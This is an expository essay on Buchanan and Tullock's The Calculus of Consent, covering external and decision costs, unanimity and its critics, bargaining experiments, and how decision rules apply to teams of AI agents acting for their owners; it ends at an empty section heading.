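# Buchanan and Tullock's Calculus of Consent: Choosing Decision Rules for Groups of People and AI Agents

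## The question the book asks and the ideas it starts from

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock apply the methods of economics to a political question: how many members of a group should have to agree before the group may act? Suppose five friends own a sailing boat and pay into a common fund for things like a new engine or a coat of paint. If any one owner may spend the money alone, the other four will sometimes pay for things they did not want. If all five must agree, nobody pays unwillingly, but one owner can block a needed repair, and reaching agreement may take many evenings. They could also require two, three or four of the five to agree.

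A decision rule is the number or share of a group's members who must agree before the group may act. "Any three of the five owners" is a decision rule, which can be written as 3/5. The rule specifies how many people must agree, but not which people. "Any one owner may spend the money" therefore differs from "Anna decides", and the other owners should fear it more because it lets all five owners spend freely instead of just one. In outline, Buchanan and Tullock's answer is that each member should add the harm she expects from decisions others make without her consent to the time and trouble of reaching agreement, and prefer the rule with the smallest total. Parliaments face the same choice, as does anyone who sets several AI systems to work together.

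### The authors and the view they opposed

James Buchanan was an economist at the University of Virginia. Gordon Tullock, who had been working on a theory of bureaucracies, came there on a research fellowship in 1958, and the two wrote most of the book in the academic year 1959–60. In their preface they credit Tullock with the central model and with insisting that they measure the time and effort it takes to reach a decision, and Buchanan with emphasizing unanimity. The book uses unanimity as its standard and argues that a sensible group departs from it because getting everyone to agree takes too much time and effort. It helped to found public choice, the field that studies politics with the tools of economics.

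Buchanan and Tullock treat government as machinery that people build to do certain things together. They reject the view, held by many earlier political theorists, that the state is a single being with a mind and values of its own. That view would make the theory of group decisions much simpler, they point out, because one would only have to find out what the state wanted. They also reject the milder belief in a "public interest" that exists apart from the interests of the members. An essay on public choice at Econlib, an online economics library, illustrates their approach with the sentence "The government decided to raise taxes." To explain that decision, one has to ask which officials introduced the bill, who voted for it and why, and who will end up paying. Buchanan and Tullock also set aside theories, including Marxist ones, in which a ruling class uses government against everyone else,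 because they think a theory of constitutions makes sense only for free people who could agree to one.

In this approach, called methodological individualism, the analyst explains what a group does by the choices of its members. Buchanan and Tullock distinguish it from individualism as a political creed, and they allow the members to be egoists, altruists or anything in between. But their analysis does require that members want different things and would still do so if they had better information.

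Buchanan and Tullock judge institutions from the same starting point. A village fire brigade is valuable only because the people who live there value it, and a baker with a wooden shop may value it much more than the owner of a stone barn. Since Buchanan and Tullock decline to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, they call a change in the rules an improvement only if it serves everyone. This is close to what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, described two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow they own in common. Both get better land, so the drainage is a Pareto improvement. If the water ran into a third neighbour's cellar, it would not be one unless the first two compensated the third for the damage. Buchanan and Tullock admit that this test is weak. It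 cannot be used to judge a change that helps ninety-nine people a great deal and hurts one person slightly.

An externality is an effect that one person's action has on others who had no say in it. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a colleague's car. You may dislike its colour, but you would probably still leave the choice to your colleague, because a common rule about car colours would bind you too. So an externality alone does not justify a collective decision; one has to compare it with the trouble the decision would bring. They use the term external cost for the loss that a member expects from what others do without her consent, whether those others act alone or as a group. A tax that a majority imposes on an unwilling minority is therefore an external cost, as is the water in the cellar.

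### Wicksell's proposal for taxes

Knut Wicksell (1851–1926), a Swedish economist and social reformer, had already tried to make consent a practical test for government. In an 1896 essay on just taxation, he argued that citizens should pay no more for a public service than they think it is worth, as when they buy something in a shop. He therefore proposed that parliament vote on each new item of spending together with the taxes to fund it, and pass the package only if everyone, or nearly everyone, approved.

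Wicksell reasoned that if a project yields more than it costs, some division of the cost will leave every party with a gain (quoted at length in Thomas 2023, *Knut Wicksell*). Suppose a bridge costs 100 and is worth 60, 50 and 10 to three farmers, or 120 in total. Equal shares of about 33 would leave the third farmer 23 worse off, so he would refuse. Shares of 50, 42 and 8 would leave the farmers with gains of 10, 8 and 2, so all three could accept. If the bridge were worth only 90 in total, no division could satisfy everyone. Wicksell concluded that if a parliament cannot find any division that all parties approve, the project is not worth its cost.

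That last step is weaker than the rest, because the third farmer may claim that the bridge is worth nothing to him, hoping to cross it free, or may refuse his consent until the others pay him for it. The talks can then fail even though the bridge is well worth building. *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026) describes both difficulties and reports that Wicksell settled for very large majorities, such as three quarters or seven eighths. But Wicksell never included the time and effort needed to reach agreement in his reasoning about which rule is best. Tullock points this out in an appendix and adds that he and Buchanan had made the same mistake in their earlier papers. Correcting it is the book's main addition to Wicksell's work.

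The other change concerns when everyone must agree. According to Ståhl's *Award ceremony speech* for Buchanan's 1986 prize in economics, Buchanan, inspired by Wicksell, had been working since 1949 on how unanimity could guide decisions about taxes and spending. Wicksell wanted near-unanimity for every package of spending and taxes. *The Calculus of Consent* instead requires unanimity when choosing the rules under which a parliament will later spend and tax.

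Wicksell held that consent produces just taxes only if property is justly distributed to begin with, and he wanted inheritance taxes to bring that about. Filoso argues that Buchanan kept the requirement of consent but dropped this precondition. This may overstate the contrast, since Thomas notes that Buchanan also defended inheritance taxes, partly on similar grounds. Still, the worry applies to any theory built on agreement, because a person with little to fall back on may accept terms that a richer person would reject.

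### Choosing rules and choosing under them

Econlib's biography of Buchanan uses the comparison with a game to explain the difference between two levels of choice. The first, constitutional choice, is the choice of the rules by which a group will make its later decisions, and the second is everything the group then decides under those rules. Card players, for example, settle the rules before the deal and then play their hands. Before the deal, a player's only reason to count aces high or low is that it makes for a better game, but once she has seen her cards she may have a strong opinion.

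Buchanan and Tullock use the word "constitution" for any set of rules that people agree on in advance, and they give their own preface as an example. Each expected to be tempted later to take credit for the book's good parts and blame the other for its errors, so they used the preface to record who had contributed what while they could still agree.

The separation matters because a boat owner who is choosing a rule cannot tell whether next year she will want a new engine or object to paying for one. She has to judge the rule by how it will affect her over many decisions, and she and the other four may agree on a rule even if they would never agree about the engine. She may well accept majority rule, even though she will lose some votes, because the evenings it saves matter more to her. For Buchanan and Tullock, majority rule has no authority apart from such an agreement. *Political Economy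 with a Normative Purpose* (Vanberg, 2026) stresses this point against the habit of treating majority rule and democracy as the same thing.

But choosing a decision rule is itself a group decision, so the group needs a rule for making it. Suppose three of the five boat owners want majority rule and two want unanimity. Majority rule wins if they decide by majority vote, but not if all five must agree. They therefore have to choose a rule for this vote first, and before that a rule for making that choice, and so on without end. Buchanan and Tullock call this a problem of infinite regression. In a footnote they report a critic's remark that the problem is not limited to politics, because whenever people choose by some criterion, one can ask how they chose the criterion.

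Buchanan and Tullock avoid this problem by assuming that everyone must agree at the constitutional stage. If every member wants something done and the group has the power to do it, the group will do it under any decision rule. In a group of five, for example, five votes are enough whether the rule requires three, four or five, so nobody needs to know which rule is in force. Their second reason, which also underlies their use of the Pareto test, is that when everyone agrees, there is no need to weigh one member's gain against another's loss.

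Buchanan and Tullock use the assumption of unanimous consent to judge rules, and do not suppose that any country's citizens ever met and voted unanimously. An existing constitution passes their test if there is no change to it that all citizens could accept, so many different constitutions could pass. The assumption ends the regress wherever the members agree, but it does not help the boat owners who split three to two. They stay with whatever arrangement they already had, which may have come about by chance or force. Rae's *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (online 2014) argues that consensual decision is logically unattainable because members of a group cannot escape being vulnerable to the authority of others. This objection seems hard to dismiss, since a single veto can leave an owner who wants a leak mended with a leaking boat to which she never consented.

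Buchanan and Tullock also assume that before people bargain over rules, they have defined rights over themselves and their property, and that someone enforces those rights. Without this step, they write, "we do not really know what individuals we are discussing." If one owner can sail away with the boat, it hardly matters how the other four vote. Writers in this field use "anarchy" to mean a condition in which individuals interact without any enforced common rules, which need not involve violence or disorder. Whether people could get from anarchy to a constitution by agreement is a separate debate.

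### Two kinds of group of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal someone has set it. An agent asked to get the boat's engine repaired might compare boatyards, write to them, book a date and pay the bill. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Buchanan used the same terms for people when he wrote, in a passage Vanberg quotes, that individuals may hand decisions over to agents as long as they remain the principals.

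Suppose first that each of the five owners has her own agent, instructed to look after her interests in the boat. Buchanan and Tullock's question then applies almost unchanged. If any three agents can commit the common fund, the other two owners may have to pay for a refit they did not want, and if all five must agree, any one agent can block a repair. The loss falls on the owner, whether or not the agent itself has anything at stake. Buchanan and Tullock remark that replacing "individual" with "group" throughout their analysis would not much affect the results, so they did not think each member had to be a single person who speaks for himself. They kept to individuals because, in their view, choices ultimately take place only in individual minds. An agent's vote therefore expresses consent only to the extent that it reflects its owner's choice, and an agent that has misunderstood its owner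 can vote yes without her having consented to anything.

Now suppose that the owners jointly set up five agents and give them all the same instruction, to keep the boat seaworthy at the lowest cost. The book fits this team less well, because Buchanan and Tullock assume that interests differ "for reasons other than those of ignorance". If the agents really do share one goal, they will disagree only through ignorance or error. Buchanan and Tullock knew of a separate "theory of teams", which dealt with decision rules inside organisations whose goals can be specified fairly exactly, but they had not seen it applied to political rules. They also grant that voting is sometimes a way of finding out what is true, though they doubt that this is typical of politics.

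The number of agents who must agree matters even when the whole team shares one goal. One agent may misread a survey of the hull and want to replace sound timber. If any single agent can place the order, the owners will sometimes pay for unnecessary work. Requiring more agents to agree will catch some of these mistakes, provided they don't all misread the survey in the same way, but it will also take more time and computing. The owners therefore face the same kind of trade-off as before, except that they now weigh the time and computing needed for agreement against damage to a goal that all the agents share.

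## Estimating the harm from other people's decisions

A group needs a decision rule only for the matters it decides together, so Buchanan and Tullock begin by asking which matters those should be. A member can expect external costs whether people act alone or as a group, but if the group decides, she also bears a decision cost, which is the time and effort she spends on the talks plus the opportunities she loses while people argue. Her external cost and decision cost add up to her interdependence cost, the total she expects to bear because people's actions affect one another.

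### Individuals, contracts or the group

For any activity, "from tooth-brushing to nuclear disarmament", Buchanan and Tullock have each person compare three costs. The first, *a*, is the external cost she expects if everyone acts alone within their existing rights. The second, *b*, is her cost if the people affected make private contracts to reduce the harm, which is mostly the trouble of negotiating. The third, *g*, is her cost if the group decides, assuming for now that it uses the best available rule. She should want the group to decide only if *g* is the smallest.

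Contracts work best for developments like a suburban shopping centre. The land is worth more if developed as a whole, and it has few enough owners that a developer can usually strike a deal with all of them. Contracts are harder to arrange in an established residential district. Everyone there wants to protect the quiet and the view, and a single company could do so by buying all the houses, but any one homeowner can demand most of the gain as the price of selling. Zoning by the town may then be the better option. So it may make sense for people in the old part of a town to vote for zoning and for landowners at its edge to oppose it. Drivers can't all contract with one another over traffic lights, but a badly placed light does little damage, so *g* is low even if a single official decides.

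For the colour of a colleague's car, *a* is the smallest figure even though the colour affects others. A collective decision can also make sense where private action would leave no external harm. Towns without a public fire service often have volunteer brigades, and private arrangements like these may remove the external harm completely. A public service may still be cheaper to run, but handing the matter to the group creates an external cost, because a majority can then tax people who do not want to pay. Anything that makes contracts easier to negotiate, as AI agents might, lowers *b* and leaves less for the group to decide.

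In the book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock drop the assumption that the group uses the best rule. Suppose each of the five boat owners expects to lose 40 a year without a common fund, because nobody pays for repairs that benefit everyone. If there is a fund and any one owner can draw on it, each expects to lose 60 a year to purchases she did not want. If all five must agree, there are no unwanted purchases, but she expects to lose 55 to long evenings and postponed repairs. Suppose her total expected loss is 38 if two must agree, 28 if three must and 30 if four must. She is then better off with the fund only if the rule requires two, three or four owners to agree.

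We therefore can't tell whether a service should be under public control without knowing how the public will make decisions about it. Buchanan and Tullock complain that most scholars overlooked this and unknowingly wrote as if states always acted with everyone's consent.

### How the expected harm falls as more people must agree

Let *N* be the number of people in the group and *k* the number who must agree. The external-cost function C(*k*) gives the external cost that one member expects from all the group's future decisions in one field of activity, with later losses discounted to their present value. The function can differ between members and, for the same member, between fields such as roads and courts.

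Buchanan and Tullock expect C(*k*) to fall as *k* rises and to reach zero when *k* equals *N*. They give no formula, but a simple case shows the mechanism. Suppose the group takes *m* decisions, and exactly *k* members pass each one at the expense of all the others, who lose *L* apiece. If our member is as likely as anyone to be among the supporters, her chance of being left out is (*N* − *k*)/*N*, so

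C(*k*) = *m* × *L* × (*N* − *k*)/*N*.

With five owners, ten decisions and a loss of 10 each time, she expects to lose 80 if one owner can decide, 40 if three must agree and nothing if all five must agree. In practice *m* will probably fall as well, because a proposal that needs more supporters is harder to pass. The curve reaches zero at unanimity because a member who can block a decision will not agree to one that harms her.

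The real curve may have a different shape. In *The Value of Formalism*, Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013) simulated votes among 100 people in three groups. One group tended to lose from a proposal, one to break even and one to gain. Members of the losing group lost 0.3 on average, members of the winning group gained 0.3, and everyone sometimes misjudged their own interest. When fewer than 45 votes were enough to pass a proposal, the typical voter's expected loss was a little over 0.1. That loss dropped steeply between 45 and 55 votes and stayed close to zero from there on, so requiring unanimity protected people hardly better than requiring 60 votes.

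This result depends on voters facing a ready-made proposal that does as much harm as good, since such a proposal rarely gets many more than half the votes. Buchanan and Tullock instead imagined people designing a proposal to suit just as many supporters as they need, so sixty people could still exploit the other forty. Dougherty and colleagues also found that C(*k*) can rise over part of its range. If successive proposals become steadily worse for one group, a low threshold lets an early, mild one pass, while a medium threshold blocks it and lets a harsher one pass later.

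### When anyone may order street repairs

At the far left of the curve *k* is 1, so any member can commit the whole group. Each member can spend the others' money as freely as they spend hers, but her gains do not offset her losses. Buchanan and Tullock explain why with the example of a town that pays for its streets out of a property tax. Any resident may order repairs, and the tax rate adjusts automatically to cover the bill.

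Say the town has 100 households that pay equal shares of tax, and each lives on its own street. Repaving a street costs 1,000 and is worth 200 to the household that lives there. That household pays only 10, a hundredth of the cost, so it orders the work and comes out 190 ahead. But when all 100 households do this, each pays 1,000 in tax for repaving worth 200 to it, and ends up 800 worse off.

Few towns have such a rule, but Buchanan and Tullock think legislatures come close to it when they grant every request that meets some test of "need", or when they give away things that people use individually. They expect the rule to do much more damage than leaving people to themselves. Property law limits what neighbours may do to one another. A factory owner may soil the washing next door but cannot bill the neighbours for the chimney. People have much weaker protection against what others do in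 the name of the group.

By the same figures, the rule is much worse than a dictatorship. If the town makes one household road commissioner, and it is as selfish as the rest, it will repave its own street. Each of the other households then loses 10 instead of 800, and the commissioner loses nothing. Buchanan and Tullock leave dictatorship out of the function C(*k*) because the harm it does to a member depends on whether she is the dictator, whereas C(*k*) describes a member who cannot tell whether she will be among those who decide.

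The 800 in this example is all waste, because each household pays for work that costs more than it is worth. If a majority just took money from a minority, nothing would be wasted, and a member who expected to take as often as she paid would break even over time. Buchanan and Tullock raise this difficulty in their thirteenth chapter, *Pareto Optimality, External Costs, and Income Redistribution*. If members can freely pay one another for their support, the external cost of a pure transfer appears to be zero under every rule. But a member who fears a bad year more than she enjoys a good one has reason to want protection from such transfers, even if they cancel out on average.

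Setting gains against losses in this way also raises a moral doubt. In a community of thieves, everyone may steal about as much as they lose, but theft may still be wrong. Brennan (2012), in *Politics-as-exchange and The Calculus of Consent*, uses this comparison to question whether external costs and decision costs belong on the same scale. A member chooses to spend an evening in talks, but others force an external cost on her. If force is bad in itself, external costs should count for more than their monetary value, and the best rule will be closer to unanimity than Buchanan and Tullock's method implies.

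### Property rights and routine services

How steeply the curve falls depends on what the group is deciding. Buchanan and Tullock separate decisions that change people's rights over themselves or their property from decisions about ordinary government services, such as schools, policing, fire precautions and mosquito control.

Suppose a homeowner's neighbour wants to turn his house into a garage on a street zoned only for homes. If the town grants the exception, her house may lose much of its value, and she loses just as much whether the rule required approval from 51 or 70 per cent of the residents. For such matters C(*k*) stays high across most rules and drops sharply only near unanimity. She may then accept very long negotiations in return for something close to a veto, and if she cannot have one, she may prefer that the group stay out of the matter. Buchanan and Tullock's most familiar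 example is zoning, since many towns required near-consensus among the neighbours before changing the permitted use of a plot.

A member who loses a vote on mosquito control pays a little more tax than she would like, or sees the town drain the wrong pond first. Doing nothing would leave everyone with the mosquitoes. On this issue the group can act on a much smaller majority, because an unwelcome decision does the losers little harm and winning each further vote takes time. Buchanan and Tullock therefore consider it rational for a group to have several decision rules, with the more demanding ones for decisions that can ruin somebody.

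A group can also reduce the harm directly, without changing its decision rule. If each household had to pay for its own street, nobody would spend 1,000 on repairs worth 200, and it would be safe to let anyone order repairs. User charges of this kind, and laws that treat everyone alike, can replace a requirement for a larger majority.

Buchanan and Tullock concluded from this that some renewed restraint on intervention in the economy might be desirable. They wrote that Western countries had abolished many constitutional limits on it over the previous three decades. Their conclusion follows if one measures harm against what people already own. But a tenant with no savings has little to fear from confiscation, and may have more to fear from a rule that lets property owners block a housing law.

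### Whether a veto removes the harm

The seventh chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, is about the claim that external cost is zero under unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock begin with an oil field. Many owners drill into one pool, and each barrel one owner pumps leaves less for the rest, so they may all want a common limit. Suppose one owner has more modern equipment than most. If a majority sets the quotas, his may suit the others' equipment and not his own, so only a veto protects him completely.

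Buchanan and Tullock then turn to harm from private action, such as factory smoke. If the smoke costs the residents 100 and a filter costs 60, the residents can pay for the filter and everyone can agree to the plan. If the filter costs 150, the residents won't offer enough to persuade the factory's owners to install it, and the externality, they write, is "only apparent and not real". They assume here that bargaining costs nothing.

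Rae's essay, first published in 1975, quotes this passage and calls it analytically incorrect. The smoke still soils the laundry, which Buchanan and Tullock had counted as an external cost a chapter earlier. The residents never consented to the smoke, and their veto can't stop it because the factory's owners don't need a vote to keep making it. The owners, however, can veto any law against it. A veto over group decisions therefore also protects harms that members are already doing to one another.

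Rae refers readers to the British political philosopher Brian Barry, who had criticised the book in *Political Argument* (1965). He also quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who held that a government chooses a policy when it does nothing just as much as when it acts. In Rae's example, unanimity therefore "entitles me to retain my twenty-seventh fur coat" even if your sick child needs food. Compensation cannot solve this, since a parent without money has nothing to offer for the coat. Under unanimity, large groups could hardly change anything. By a formula Rae gives in a note, if each of 1,000 citizens has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing from a proposal, the chance that it harms nobody is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000.

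The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard made the same complaint from the other side of politics. In a passage reprinted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, he wrote that the unanimity rule only seems libertarian and turns out to be a fallacious support for the status quo. The simulations by Dougherty and colleagues also assume that keeping the status quo harms no one, because they record a loss only when a proposal passes. Their external costs omit the harm to a voter who badly needed a proposal that failed.

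Buchanan and Tullock knew that a veto over the group's decisions does not protect a person from everything others do. In their sixth chapter they wrote that a person can be sure of never suffering from others' actions only under unanimity "for all decisions, public and private". The factory's owners would then need the residents' permission to make smoke. But as Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) points out, everything people do in the protected area would also become a matter for the group, and would be unlawful until every member allowed it. Ordinary market rights give nobody that much protection. In Brennan's example, a man sets up a hamburger stand beside yours and takes some of your customers. He is within his rights, but you could stop him if you had a veto over private acts.

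So "unanimity" can mean opposite things, depending on what happens when people fail to agree. If bargaining is costless and the residents can afford to pay, the results in the factory case are as follows.

| If nobody agrees | Filter costs 60 | Filter costs 150 |
|---|---|---|
| The factory may make smoke | Residents pay between 60 and 100 for the filter | Smoke continues and residents lose 100 |
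| The factory may not make smoke | Owners pay 60 for the filter | Smoke continues and owners pay residents between 100 and 150 |

The filter is installed whenever it is worth its cost, whatever the starting point. But the starting point determines who pays for it and, when the filter is too expensive, whether the residents bear the damage or are compensated for it. Everyone has a veto in every row of the table, so we can't use the veto to decide which row is right.

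Public spending has the same ambiguity. Rae notes that under Wicksell's scheme, parliament needs near-unanimity to continue an item of spending as well as to increase it. He mentions an Indiana congressman who claimed to have voted against every non-military appropriation in one Congress. Under a strict version of Wicksell's rule, he alone could have closed down the civilian government. If existing programmes instead continued until everybody agreed to end them, one person who benefited from a programme could keep it going for ever.

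### What the defenders answer

Buchanan's defenders point out that he wanted unanimity only for constitutional choice. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) makes this case against critics who thought he would let one citizen block everyday laws. The correction is fair, but people who benefit from the existing constitution can still refuse to change it, so the same problem arises in choosing the rules. The correction also doesn't apply to the claim about the smoke, which concerns decisions made under the rules.

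Tullock replied to Rae in the same year with *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"* (Tullock 1975). In the notes, he remarks that most market transactions have only trivial effects on outsiders, so markets come close to a Pareto optimum, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. He adds that most redistribution in modern welfare states moves money between members of the middle class, with only modest amounts going from the wealthy to the poor. If so, removing the veto on the fur coat does not ensure that the sick child gets fed, which is a good reason not to idealise majority rule. Rae's point about unanimity still holds, however, because a distribution can be Pareto optimal even if the child goes hungry.

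Other defenders say that Buchanan never claimed the status quo was good. According to a contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), he gave it no moral weight and used it only as the point where any analysis has to start. Michael Munger and Georg Vanberg develop this answer most fully in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (2021). They call the objection serious and divide it into two charges. The first is that demanding rules treat the alternatives unequally. If four of five owners must agree to a change, for example, the old arrangement stays whether three owners want the change or only two do. The second is that such rules give extra power to whoever prefers the status quo.

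Munger and Vanberg accept that the existing arrangement gets special treatment, but they ask what the critics would put in place of agreement. Anyone who calls a starting point unjust, or a change an improvement, needs a "measuring stick" independent of what people agree to, and Buchanan doubted that anyone had one. In a 1975 exchange that Munger and Vanberg quote, he asked "who are you and I to impose our private values" on everyone else. For the same reason, he insisted that the losers from a reform must actually receive compensation. An economist who calculates that the winners could have paid the losers is only guessing at what the losers would have accepted.

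This reply shows that the critics need to argue for which starting point is fair. It does not show that the existing one is fair, and, as Wicksell saw, agreement cannot show that either. Munger and Vanberg also mention a milder reading of Buchanan, on which unanimous agreement is sufficient but not necessary to make a change legitimate. On that reading, he could grant that the residents have a just complaint about the smoke. Buchanan later conceded, in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of his book *The Limits of Liberty*, that his account of how people could agree on rights and government applied only to a community whose members live for ever, and not to real people, who inherit arrangements made by earlier generations.

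Part of the dispute is about how to classify the loss when a useful change fails. Buchanan and Tullock treat it as a decision cost, a category that includes "the opportunity costs of bargains that are never made". *The Disunity of Unanimity* (2003) supports them, arguing that when bargaining is costly, a unanimity rule can defeat a measure that every member favours in principle. So if the boat leaks because the five owners could not agree how to divide the bill, Buchanan and Tullock count the leak as a decision cost. But suppose the fifth owner would lose from the repair, and the owner who sleeps in the wet cabin cannot afford to compensate him. Buchanan and Tullock would then record no cost, because no bargain has failed and the group has imposed nothing on anyone. If she counts the wet cabin as a harm, her own external-cost curve may stop falling before *k* reaches five, and she may prefer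 a smaller majority even if bargaining takes her no time or effort.

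## Estimating the cost of reaching agreement

When more members must agree, each has less to fear from the others' decisions, but reaching agreement takes more work. Buchanan and Tullock describe that work with a second function, D(*k*), the decision cost one member expects if *k* of the *N* members must agree. D(*k*) is lowest when *k* is 1, because a member can then act without asking anyone, and highest when *k* equals *N*. In chapter 8, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they explain why D(*k*) rises with *k*.

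### Why people haggle over a deal that suits them all

Two neighbours want a fence that costs 100 and is worth 80 to each of them. If each pays between 20 and 80, neither is worse off. Buchanan and Tullock call the set of such terms the bargaining range. Each neighbour would rather pay 20 than 50, so each pretends not to care much about the fence. An evening of haggling may shift 10 from one to the other, but it takes up both neighbours' time without increasing their combined gain of 60.

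People rarely haggle like this in a competitive market, because a baker who asks double the usual price loses the customer to the baker next door. But members of a group have to agree with one another and usually can't turn to someone else instead.

If only decision costs mattered, it would be best to let one person decide everything. Buchanan and Tullock therefore tease those who think that the common good is easy to discover and that everyone in politics pursues it, saying they ought to favour a benevolent dictator, since parliaments would only waste time. Slow democratic procedures make sense if people want different things and need protection from one another.

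### Members who can be replaced and members who cannot

Suppose any three of the five boat owners can decide to buy a new engine. If one of three supporters demands a discount on her share of the bill, the other two can approach either of the remaining owners instead, and she may lose her place in the deal. Under the unanimity rule, nobody can replace her. If the engine is worth 50 more to the five owners than it costs, she can deprive the group of the whole 50 by refusing, so she may ask for most of it in return for her consent. Refusing a beneficial agreement in order to win a larger share of the gain is called holding out.

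When a rule requires *k* of *N* votes, there are *N* − *k* possible replacements. Among five owners, that means two replacements if the rule requires three votes, one if it requires four, and none if it requires five. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect D(*k*) to rise slowly at first and steeply near unanimity.

Buchanan and Tullock illustrate the steep part of the cost curve with the "20 per cent protest rule", under which some towns granted a landowner an exception from the zoning rules unless 20 per cent of the nearby property owners objected. On a street of 20 owners, someone who holds out for more money must find three others to protest with him. He will hesitate to refuse a reasonable offer of compensation from the landowner, because he may fail to find them and end up with nothing. If the town required everyone's consent, he could block the exception alone.

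Buchanan and Tullock draw a separate curve to show how decision costs depend on the size of the group. Let V(*n*) be a member's decision cost in a group of *n* people who must all agree. In a group of two, a person who refuses a deal knows she is giving up her own gain. In a group of three, someone else may block the deal even if she makes concessions, so she is more reluctant to make them. V(*n*) therefore rises with *n*, probably at an increasing rate.

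D(*k*) describes a group of fixed size *N* as the required number of votes, *k*, grows. D(*k*) is lower than V(*k*) below unanimity, and the two curves meet at D(*N*) = V(*N*). For example, a club of 51 people who must all agree and a club of 100 in which any 51 can decide both need 51 votes, but the larger club has 49 other people to turn to if somebody is stubborn.

This difference helps explain why people hand matters to a group. A private contract to stop a nuisance needs the consent of nearly everyone involved, so its cost follows V. A group that decides by majority incurs only D(*k*), so it may be able to deal with a nuisance that would persist under private contracts.

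Miettinen and Vanberg (2024), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, turned the argument about replacement into a mathematical model. Before each round of talks over a sum of money, every player may announce a minimum share and try to bind herself to reject anything less. A head of government does something similar by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Each commitment fails with a certain probability, which leaves the player free to accept less. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division.

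If the rule allows even one player to be left out, the proposer leaves out whoever demands most. Each player then has a reason to ask for slightly less than the others, and in equilibrium the group agrees at once. Under unanimity, there is always an equilibrium in which all players make extreme demands, each hoping the others' commitments will fail. If commitments are unlikely to hold, every equilibrium involves some delay, and the problem gets worse as the number of players grows. In this model, D(*k*) is therefore zero up to *k* = *N* − 1 and jumps at *k* = *N*.

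Miettinen and Vanberg mention the Turkish president's public stance on Finland's and Sweden's applications to join NATO, which observers saw as an attempt to win concessions. They conclude that requiring all but one to agree would restore full efficiency. But their players only divide money, and a proposer can leave someone out without reducing the total. That would be harder in an agreement to clean up a river, for example, if the excluded country lies upstream.

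### Smaller groups and the option to leave

Buchanan and Tullock compare a country of 100 voters with one of 1,000. A simple majority takes 51 votes in the small country and 501 in the large one, so reaching agreement should take less time and effort in the small one. The harm a decision can do to a citizen may be much the same in both. They conclude that the small country can decide more matters collectively, and that when both countries decide a matter collectively, the small one should usually require a larger share of its citizens to agree.

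Buchanan and Tullock also use this to find the best size for a political unit. A unit should take in its neighbours as long as the harm they would do by deciding separately exceeds the extra cost of deciding together. Their example is elementary schooling, which affects a child's family most, the local community less and people in distant states only slightly. Suppose a family expects to lose 60 a year from other places' school policies if each village decides for itself, 25 if each county does and 20 if each state does. Taking part in the decision costs the family 5 in a village, 15 in a county and 40 in a state. The total is lowest for the county, at 40, compared with 65 for the village and 60 for the state, so the family should prefer the county.

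Small units have a further advantage if people can move between them. If moving to the next town costs a tenant 50, she has no reason to put up with decisions that would cost her more than 50, or to spend more than 50 persuading her neighbours. The option to leave therefore limits both her external cost and her decision cost. It protects a homeowner less well than Buchanan and Tullock suggest, because if the town's decision has lowered the value of her house, she still bears that loss when she sells and leaves.

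Agreement should also be easier among people who resemble one another, since each can guess what the others want and how they bargain. Such a community can more easily work under a demanding rule but has less need of one, because its members' decisions are less likely to hurt each other. A deeply divided community has more need of vetoes but would find it harder to reach agreement with them, so Buchanan and Tullock would have it decide fewer things together. They suggest that many activities suited to collective control in Sweden should stay private in India, Switzerland or the United States. They add in a footnote that people who enjoy political debate will mind long talks less and should choose more demanding rules.

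### A test with twenty pounds

People may not bargain harder when they have a veto. They might instead accept a poor offer because they do not want to be the one who ruins the deal. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested this with 48 students at Oxford. In each of 15 periods, the students formed new groups of three and divided £20. Each player proposed a division, all three voted on every proposal, and the computer picked one at random to count. If it failed, the sum shrank by 10 per cent and a new round began. Half the students needed two votes out of three to pass a proposal, and the other half needed all three. At the end, each student received the earnings from one randomly chosen period.

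The standard theory assumes that players care only about money and reason correctly about later rounds. If a proposal fails, 90 per cent of the pie is left. Each player has the same chances in the next round, so she can expect a third of that, or 30 per cent of the original pie, and should accept any offer above this. Under majority rule, the proposer offers slightly more than 30 per cent to one player, gives nothing to the other and keeps about 70 per cent. Under unanimity, he makes that offer to both and keeps about 40 per cent. The theory therefore predicts that the two rules lead to very different shares but cause no delay.

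Under majority rule, 87 per cent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70 per cent under unanimity. A failed proposal destroyed £2, so the expected first-round loss per group was about 26 pence under majority rule and 60 pence under unanimity.

The veto protected players from being left out. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each player at least 30 per cent. Under majority rule, about half of the proposals in the first period were equal splits, but the students soon learned that they needed only one other vote. In the last ten periods, more than three quarters of proposals gave one player nothing. Proposers who left someone out still offered their partner 42 per cent on average, more than the theory predicts.

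The lower success rate under unanimity could arise without anyone holding out, because unanimity requires more votes. Suppose each of the two other players independently accepts a proposal with a probability of 80 per cent under either rule. The proposal will then pass 64 per cent of the time under unanimity, which needs both of them, and 96 per cent of the time under majority rule, which needs only one. The offers also differ between the rules, so Miller and Vanberg compared how people responded to similar offers.

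Miller and Vanberg found no difference between the rules for offers above 31 per cent, as students accepted about 90 per cent of these under both. For offers of about 30 per cent, the dividing line in theory, students rejected 64 per cent under unanimity and 48 per cent under majority rule. Students rejected all lower offers under unanimity and 92 per cent of them under majority rule. The difference for low offers remained when Miller and Vanberg accounted for the exact shares offered. They suggest that a player who votes no under majority rule risks getting nothing in the next round, while a player with a veto does not.

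These players gained very little by holding out. In the 22 cases where a no vote under unanimity led to a second round, the average rejected offer was 28 per cent of £20, or £5.60. The next offer averaged 32 per cent of the remaining £18, or £5.76. Refusing gained the player about 16 pence on average and cost the group £2.

### Groups of seven

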